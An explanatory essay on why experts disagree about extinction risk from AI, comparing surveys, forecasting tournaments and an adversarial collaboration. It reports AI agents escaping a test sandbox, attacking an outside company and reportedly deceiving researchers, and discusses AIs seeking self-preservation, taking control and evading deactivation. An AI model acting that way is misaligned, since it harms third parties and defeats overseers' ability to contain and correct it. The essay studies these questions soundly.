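# Expert disagreement about extinction risk from AI, and what it should mean for public policy

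## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about extinction from AI?

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could kill every human being, and so do the small group who developed the present technology. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of this within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, though he added that nobody really knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Three weeks later Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The two men shared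 the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. Both understand neural networks, so a lack of that knowledge doesn't explain their disagreement.

The argument is much older than today's chatbots, but it became public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 AI scientists signed, according to If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 99% could both sign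 it. Most of the argument since then has been about where the risk falls between those two figures.

### What a number refers to

Extinction means that every human dies. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its own future, although people may go on living. A global catastrophe is smaller, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, defines it as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also uses a threshold of about 10%, but it counts everyone affected, not only those killed, and assumes that the world can eventually recover. It reserves the word "existential" for losses from which humanity could never regain its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

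Existential risk includes extinction, so a person's estimate of existential risk can't be lower than their estimate of extinction risk, and it may be much higher. People often use the informal term p(doom), meaning someone's probability of an AI-caused existential disaster, without defining it or specifying a date.

An imaginary researcher shows how much this matters. She gives a 30% chance that AI better than humans at most tasks arrives by 2036, and a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100. If it does arrive, she thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential disaster, and that half of those disasters would kill everyone. Assume too that any disaster follows soon after the arrival. Her beliefs never change, and yet she can truthfully give any of these answers:

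| Outcome | By 2036 | By 2100 | If such AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 3% | 9% | 10% |
| Everyone dies, or humanity permanently loses control | 6% | 18% | 20% |

A headline that sets her 3% against a colleague's 20% might be reporting no disagreement at all.

Real people's estimates vary in the same way. Besides the 10% he discussed with the BBC, Hinton has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades (quoted in Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Taken literally, the two estimates together put at least half of the danger in the next ten years. *If Anyone Builds It* reports a third figure, above 50%, as his "independent personal assessment". All three concern the death of everybody, so the outcome can't explain the difference. Presumably "independent" means before he allows for colleagues who disagree with him, which would make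 the third figure an answer to a different question.

Some denials of extinction risk also apply only up to a certain date and don't address later decades. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, denies that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), but insists that many other risks from AI are real. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has put the chance of extinction by 2030 at virtually nil, according to Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

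### The argument in four steps

The case for the risk comes in many versions. Most of them need four claims:

1. AI comes to surpass humans at most tasks.
2. Its goals are not reliably the ones its makers intended.
3. It gains the means to override people.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

Doubts about AI's capabilities are largely about when superhuman AI could arrive and which methods could produce it. In *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. LeCun expects little from current methods. He argued in Seoul in October that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, as 박 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.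 He wants a new kind of system that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. His argument is a reason to doubt that current methods will lead to superhuman AI, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

Many researchers also doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about common objections to worrying about AI risk, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence of which objections experts hold than of how common each one is.

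Experts disagree more sharply over the claim about goals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview in which Hinton imagines people asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He says a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that nobody meant that. But a smart system may still derive subgoals, such as staying in operation or gaining control, because these help with almost any task. Safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Sceptics who disagree at this step reject the idea that a machine would have aims at all. Of Field's respondents, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own.

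Hinton and LeCun even read the same event in opposite ways. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton stressed that the agents worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers. LeCun told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" inside leaky, badly designed sandboxes. Both can be right, because an agent that attacks an outside company to complete its exercise has done what it was told but not what was intended, and the second claim is about that gap. LeCun's reading matters more for a later step in the argument, since ordinary engineering can repair the fault if it lay in the sandbox.

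Experts also disagree about whether an AI would have the means to cause extinction. Hinton thinks it could cause chaos "just by talking to people", design biological viruses or mount devastating cyberattacks. A sceptic on this point accepts that an AI could be very intelligent and have the wrong aims, but doubts that intelligence alone would give it power over armies, factories and several billion scattered people.

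The four claims support only the conclusion that humans would lose control of AI. Hinton says a much smarter AI would often take over simply "because that’s the way to get stuff done". It would kill everyone only if it had some further reason to, or as a side effect of something else it did. So a person can accept the whole argument and still think extinction is much less likely than loss of control.

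Some sceptics reject the last claim, that nobody stops the AI, because they trust the off switch or the engineers. In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a five-point scale of agreement, the academics averaged 2.93 and the safety researchers averaged 1.29, which is close to the strongest disagreement. LeCun is among those who trust the engineers. He calls the recent incidents "totally preventable", and in Seoul he argued that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no overwhelming system can appear without warning. Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists drew a different lesson from the incidents. In October they signed a letter, described by Constantin, calling for a new international organisation that would decide how securely developers must confine models with hacking abilities and would log every escape.

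The argument needs all four claims, so their probabilities multiply, with each one estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives every claim 90% gets a total of about 66%, while someone who gives every claim 50% gets 6%. Someone who gives three claims 90% and the other 10% gets 7%, almost the same total for a different reason. This calculation covers only one route to disaster, though. Grey and Segerie also describe misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by designing a pathogen, and systemic risks, in which societies gradually hand over control. Neither requires an AI with goals of its own, so refuting the second claim would lower the total risk, but not to zero.

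### Four positions

The most pessimistic people in this debate are nearly certain of disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% (Field notes). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a prediction that depends on someone building AI far smarter than humans, and they want nobody to build it.

A larger group regards the risk as substantial, from a few per cent to around even odds. Most of Hinton's estimates fall in this range, and Bengio shares his deep concern, as do some people inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, on 8 September 2026, warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions), answered that Coxon was "correct" and that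 the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).

LeCun is the best-known expert who considers the risk negligible. *If Anyone Builds It* also lists Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, among the scientists who think the alarm is unjustified.

That view is easily confused with the claim that nobody can produce a meaningful estimate, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have defended at length. Someone who accepts their claim has no more reason to say "almost zero" than "20%". The camps overlap, since Hinton offers a number while also saying that nobody knows how to arrive at one. Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor all contributed to the safety report that Bengio chaired.

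### Who is an expert on this?

Machine-learning researchers know how developers train AI systems and how those systems fail. This gives them no special knowledge of machines that don't exist yet, or of how governments would react to them. Many also haven't followed the debate closely, and 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Safety specialists know the arguments and the relevant experiments, but they tend to have chosen their work because they were worried about AI. Those in Field's sample, most of whom came through a single fellowship programme, were also somewhat less familiar with the harder parts of ordinary machine learning.

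Company insiders can see unreleased models and internal failures that outsiders hear about late or never. Marcus reasonably argues that Coxon, as a former employee, can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. Of these groups, only forecasters have a measured record of accuracy, but they earned it mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years. Economists and political scientists study how institutions, markets and states behave under pressure. Their work bears directly on whether anyone would stop a dangerous system, but much less on whether such a system is technically possible.

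An expert's authority on a risk normally comes from past cases. A surgeon who quotes a 2% chance of death can point to earlier operations. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, or a near miss that everyone accepts as one, so no group of experts has been able to correct its judgement against results. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature field, and argues that this immaturity is less comforting than it was in early nuclear physics. Physicists had to understand a nuclear bomb before they could build one, whereas AI companies grow systems whose inner workings they don't understand. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the disagreement, but the field's immaturity presumably also weakens any claim that disaster is nearly certain.

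### Three questions in one

Public arguments about AI and extinction usually mix up how large the risk is, whether anyone can estimate it, and what to do about it. Huang's attack on Hinton involves all three. He sees virtually no chance of extinction by 2030, objects that Hinton's figure of 10% is "not grounded on science", and considers the warnings harmful, as Geo.tv reports. His first two points are hard to reconcile, because "virtually no chance" is also an estimate and has no more experimental support than Hinton's. Hinton made much the same objection in reply, that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, and it applies to his own estimate too.

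An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate might want strict precautions for that reason, or might want to wait until there is something to measure. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Two people who both put the risk of extinction at 5% can also disagree about policy, if one of them thinks that delaying AI would do more harm through lost medical progress than it would prevent.

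Many experts treat whether AI risks are overstated and whether they deserve concern as separate questions. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

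## How far apart are expert estimates, and what can the surveys show?

Newspapers report what Hinton and LeCun think about extinction because they are famous. Surveys can show how common their views are among less famous researchers. Individual answers range from 0% to 100%. The typical AI researcher in the largest polls answers 5% or 10%, leaders in AI safety answer about 25%, and a group of practised forecasters answered less than 0.5% in 2022. But these groups mostly answered different questions, and that, together with the choice of respondents, probably explains a good part of the spread.

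### The largest polls of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It now invites everyone it can reach who published in a given year at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, so some of those invited may never have thought about extinction.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The most general asked how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no deadline and did not separate extinction from disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public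 Event* (2026) puts the mean at 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Answers ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It excluded people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. The median on the general question was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

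The median doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months mostly because people favor round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question answered 10% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, so at most 3% answered anything in between. With so few answers in the gap, the median stays at 5% until more than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps. Across all three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 (weighting each version by the number of people who got it) to 51% in 2024, so an increase of four or five respondents in every hundred was enough to double the median. Samples this large make chance an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and a different mix of people may have replied.

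The same researchers don't agree on what should follow from their estimates. AI Impacts asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. In 2023, 39% had chosen a faster pace and 35% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. But 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it does now.

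### What forecasters say

Few AI researchers have any training in estimating probabilities, so the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included both experts and superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The organisers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to Grace and colleagues. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk answered 2%, and people who study existential risk in general answered 4.75%.

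The eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts is the tournament's best-known result, but it is imprecise. The tournament included 88 superforecasters and only 59 experts across AI, nuclear and biological risk combined. The 95% confidence interval for the median was 0.49% to 10% for AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters, so the intervals overlap slightly. The tournament is also four years old and predates most of the AI systems that people now argue about.

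The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was, under two scenarios, to cause a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause by 2100, again with rapid progress, at 15%.

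A single overall figure depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, reports that in an earlier wave experts on average gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance. That leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is very rough because it mixes medians with averages and one wave with another. A commenter on the post also argues that the organisers misreported the answers about the scenarios.

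The Institute's summary gives these catastrophe medians only for experts, so we can't tell from it whether the 2022 gap remains. It does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is harmless. Their very low figure in 2022 presumably came from doubt that a serious accident would lead to human extinction.

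### Selected groups and other questions

The highest group estimates come from people who were already worried about AI. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for existential risk in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. A commenter on the survey points out that people who are highly concerned about AI are more likely to work in AI safety, so the average estimate there will be higher than among experts in general.

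A survey at Harvard shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Before a public event on AI existential risk, the organisers asked attendees an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%, and few choices about question design could produce a gap that large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons for the difference, including changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys, but the first is that people chose to attend.

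Media polls deserve even less weight. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll by the publication Cybernews, in which 39.2% of researchers wanted slower development of frontier AI and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only 103 researchers.

Other researchers have not asked about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. These estimates are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% by 2030, but they cover much smaller events, for example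 more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Institute's threshold, a tenth of the world's population, is more than 800 million people. The experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5%. The top figure is only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had spread their choices evenly.

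*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL), reports a survey that let researchers answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

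| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts, among 59 experts in three fields | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
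| UCL, June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers (all versions) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Catastrophic outcomes of 24 risks within five years | 18 risks above 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Existential risk | Median 25% |
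| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | AI causes the death of over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) |

Only the tournament asked about extinction on its own. A newspaper that reports a 10% chance of AI "wiping out humanity" from AI Impacts' data leaves out permanent loss of control, which the question also covered, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 10% between the two outcomes. The Institute's and AI Impacts' questions each cover an outcome the other leaves out, so the Institute's can't be treated as a milder version. The Institute's includes mass death that humanity survives, and AI Impacts' includes a permanent loss of control in which nobody is killed.

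### Why 3% and 10% don't contradict each other

The UCL figure measures what worries researchers most, which is different from the probability they give to an outcome, the quantity AI Impacts measures. Articles often cite the UCL figure as a rebuttal of AI Impacts, and O'Donovan and colleagues use it in roughly that way. They call it a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks, and they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". Suppose a researcher thinks AI will almost certainly fill the internet with convincing lies, and also sees a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Asked what worries her most, she may well name the lies, because she expects to live with them. If every AI researcher thought and answered as she does, 0% would put existential risk first in the UCL survey, and the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey would be 10%.

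This seems to be close to what many researchers think. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% of an AI that causes a catastrophe, as Portfolio reports. So the respondents whose median was 10% would probably also have produced a low share for existential risk on the UCL question.

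The 3.4% figure also looks smaller than it is because the UCL team sorted the answers into 51 categories, and even the most common worry reached only about one in ten researchers. Alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, or somewhat less if the coders put some answers under more than one heading. That is still a small minority, and a government that wants AI researchers' help with the researchers' own priorities would start with misuse and misinformation. But the UCL survey didn't ask how probable researchers think extinction is, so it can't show that the other 97% consider the risk negligible.

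### How much depends on the wording

Researchers have criticized AI Impacts' questions since the 2023 results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that its questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen, what the AI could do or when.

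The questions exist in several versions, so we can check some of this. Dietterich's objection applies to a question that every respondent received. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, and the mean was 9%, well below 16.2%. If the assumption had inflated people's fears, these figures should have been the highest. Even without inflated fears, consistent respondents should have given higher figures here unless they see a lot of danger from weaker AI, because the assumption removes any chance that such machines never arrive, and an outcome can be extremely bad without being extinction.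 Wording clearly matters, presumably because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes hesitate to put much on the last one.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to dismiss. One version of the extinction question named a cause, humanity's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could do such harm. (The share answering at least 10% was 51%, against 47% for the general version, so the round-number effect exaggerates the gap between the medians here too, and chance could explain it.) Another version set a deadline of a hundred years, and its median was 5%. Neither detail changed the answers much. But two people who answer 5% may have different events in mind, and we can't tell from the survey whether they doubt that superhuman AI will arrive, that it will have the wrong goals, or that nobody will stop it.

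The wording of a question affects answers about dates much more. In the 2024 round, respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about seventy years in 2023 and could not explain it.

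In the most worrying result, the tournament's organisers found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question first showed them the odds of some very unlikely events. Someone with no sense of scale for rare events may write "5%" to mean "not very likely", then write a tiny fraction after seeing the odds of a lightning strike. The median in AI Impacts' survey varied only between 5% and 10% across different wordings, which suggests that researchers' views are much more stable. But none of those wordings included examples of rare events, so AI Impacts never tested the change that had the largest effect on the graduates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might show a similar effect, but point out that researchers have more training with numbers. They also found that people who had thought more about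 AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, whereas one would expect lower ones if the high numbers came from inexperience with small probabilities. This is only mildly reassuring, since worried people also have more reason to think about the subject.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

In 2024 about nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If their views differ from those of the researchers who replied, the results are wrong by an unknown amount.

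Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that it included extinction. AI Impacts paid each participant $50 and sent repeated reminders, which should attract people without strong feelings about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else's. These respondents had no obvious reason to take part out of concern about AI.

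For the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, had told Scientific American that surveys like this tend to attract more junior people, who get less email. But seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, so having too few senior researchers probably didn't distort the median. People in Asia were also less likely to reply. According to AI Impacts, respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so balancing the sample by region would raise the estimates slightly. The comparison doesn't address Mitchell's other objection, that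 AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics, who would presumably care more about present harms.

All this makes a huge bias unlikely, but moderate bias could still change the headline. Suppose one takes the 2024 results with no assumptions at all about the people who stayed silent. The 51% who gave at least 10% come to about 760 people, or 4% of everyone invited, and that is the only share the survey establishes for certain. Any larger figure depends on how far the others resemble them. Two less extreme cases are more useful:

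- Grace says that an informal and very small poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered 0%, and everyone else resembles the respondents, the share giving at least 10% falls from 51% to about 46%. The median then drops back below 10%.
- If researchers who put the risk below 10% were only half as likely to reply as the rest, the true share giving at least 10% is about 34%.

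Bias could therefore easily overturn the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance. The weaker claim that a large minority do would hold even if the bias were strong, and it is enough to refute the idea that hardly anyone in the field takes the risk seriously. Refuting that idea is the first reason Grace gives for running the survey.

The UCL survey has the same weakness to a greater degree. O'Donovan and colleagues put its response rate at 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who opened the questionnaire. Grace puts it at 4%, counting only the 4,260 replies the team analysed, which are 4.3% of those invited. The comparable figure for AI Impacts in 2024 is 8%. The UCL team also did not pay respondents, and it accepts that people who chose to answer are unlikely to represent the whole field perfectly.

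Who chooses to enter the field also affects every poll of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. That optimism could raise estimates of extinction risk as well, because AI must become powerful before it can cause extinction.

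### Organisers with an interest

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Critics suspect that this funding shaped the results. In the AI Impacts reply, Grace argues that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Grace adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while trying to create it.

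This is a fair answer to the charge of rigging, but an organisation can also influence a debate by choosing what to ask. When a group concerned about extinction surveys thousands of people about it, newspapers report on extinction. Half of the 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, but the headlines were about the 5% figure. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach. They say that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as though they had special access to the future, and hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and her team publishes the full spread of answers, so the objection about hiding diversity and uncertainty is overstated. The UCL team also has commitments. It studies how society governs technology, it chose a question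 on which any remote danger was likely to score low, and it presented the answer as a correction to the AI safety field. Each team's choice of question can favour the conclusion it prefers, even if the team acted in good faith.

### The missing insiders

The surveys are worst at reaching the people with the closest view of frontier AI. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered in 2023 as among those who didn't, the largest difference Grace and colleagues found between the two groups. Staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round too, according to the report on that round, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

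It isn't clear whether the missing answers would raise or lower the estimates. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the staff of frontier laboratories that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, which suggests that surveying more frontier staff would produce shorter timelines and perhaps higher estimates of the risk. In the UCL survey, however, researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Both findings may be correct, because most companies that employ AI researchers don't build frontier models. Twenty-five interviews are too few to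 settle the question, and none of the surveys in the table drew a random sample of the people who work at the frontier companies.

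## Why does the disagreement persist among well-informed people?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about extinction because they hadn't heard each other out. The 2022 tournament had ended with the two groups still far apart, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying, or that the experts had spent too long among people who shared their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this smaller and slower exercise an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. By the end, each side could explain the other's case well, but their typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

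### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. For this group, it started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

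Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control in which billions of people lived on in reasonable comfort would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

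| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers were starting to respond. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

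Lack of understanding doesn't explain the disagreement either. At the end of the study, participants listed the best three arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that the case rested on theory without real examples. Sceptics could explain instrumental convergence and why commercial pressure might make developers careless. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues claim only "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as an explanation.

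The choice of participants probably made a stalemate more likely. These sceptics had stayed below 1% through a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, so they were presumably harder to move than most. People don't often abandon their position in projects like this anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run joint studies and could look at the results, but nobody can yet do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

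### How much could the next few years settle?

A second explanation is that the two sides expect different things to happen soon. If so, they should converge as they see what happens. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, almost all of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an existential catastrophe given a "yes". The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have to be given a "no".

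A good crux is a question whose answer would bring two people's views closer together, on average across both possible answers. The best one the project found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to deactivate them outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

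Here is the calculation for the middle pair of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. Blake is a sceptic and Yael is concerned (both names are aliases).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

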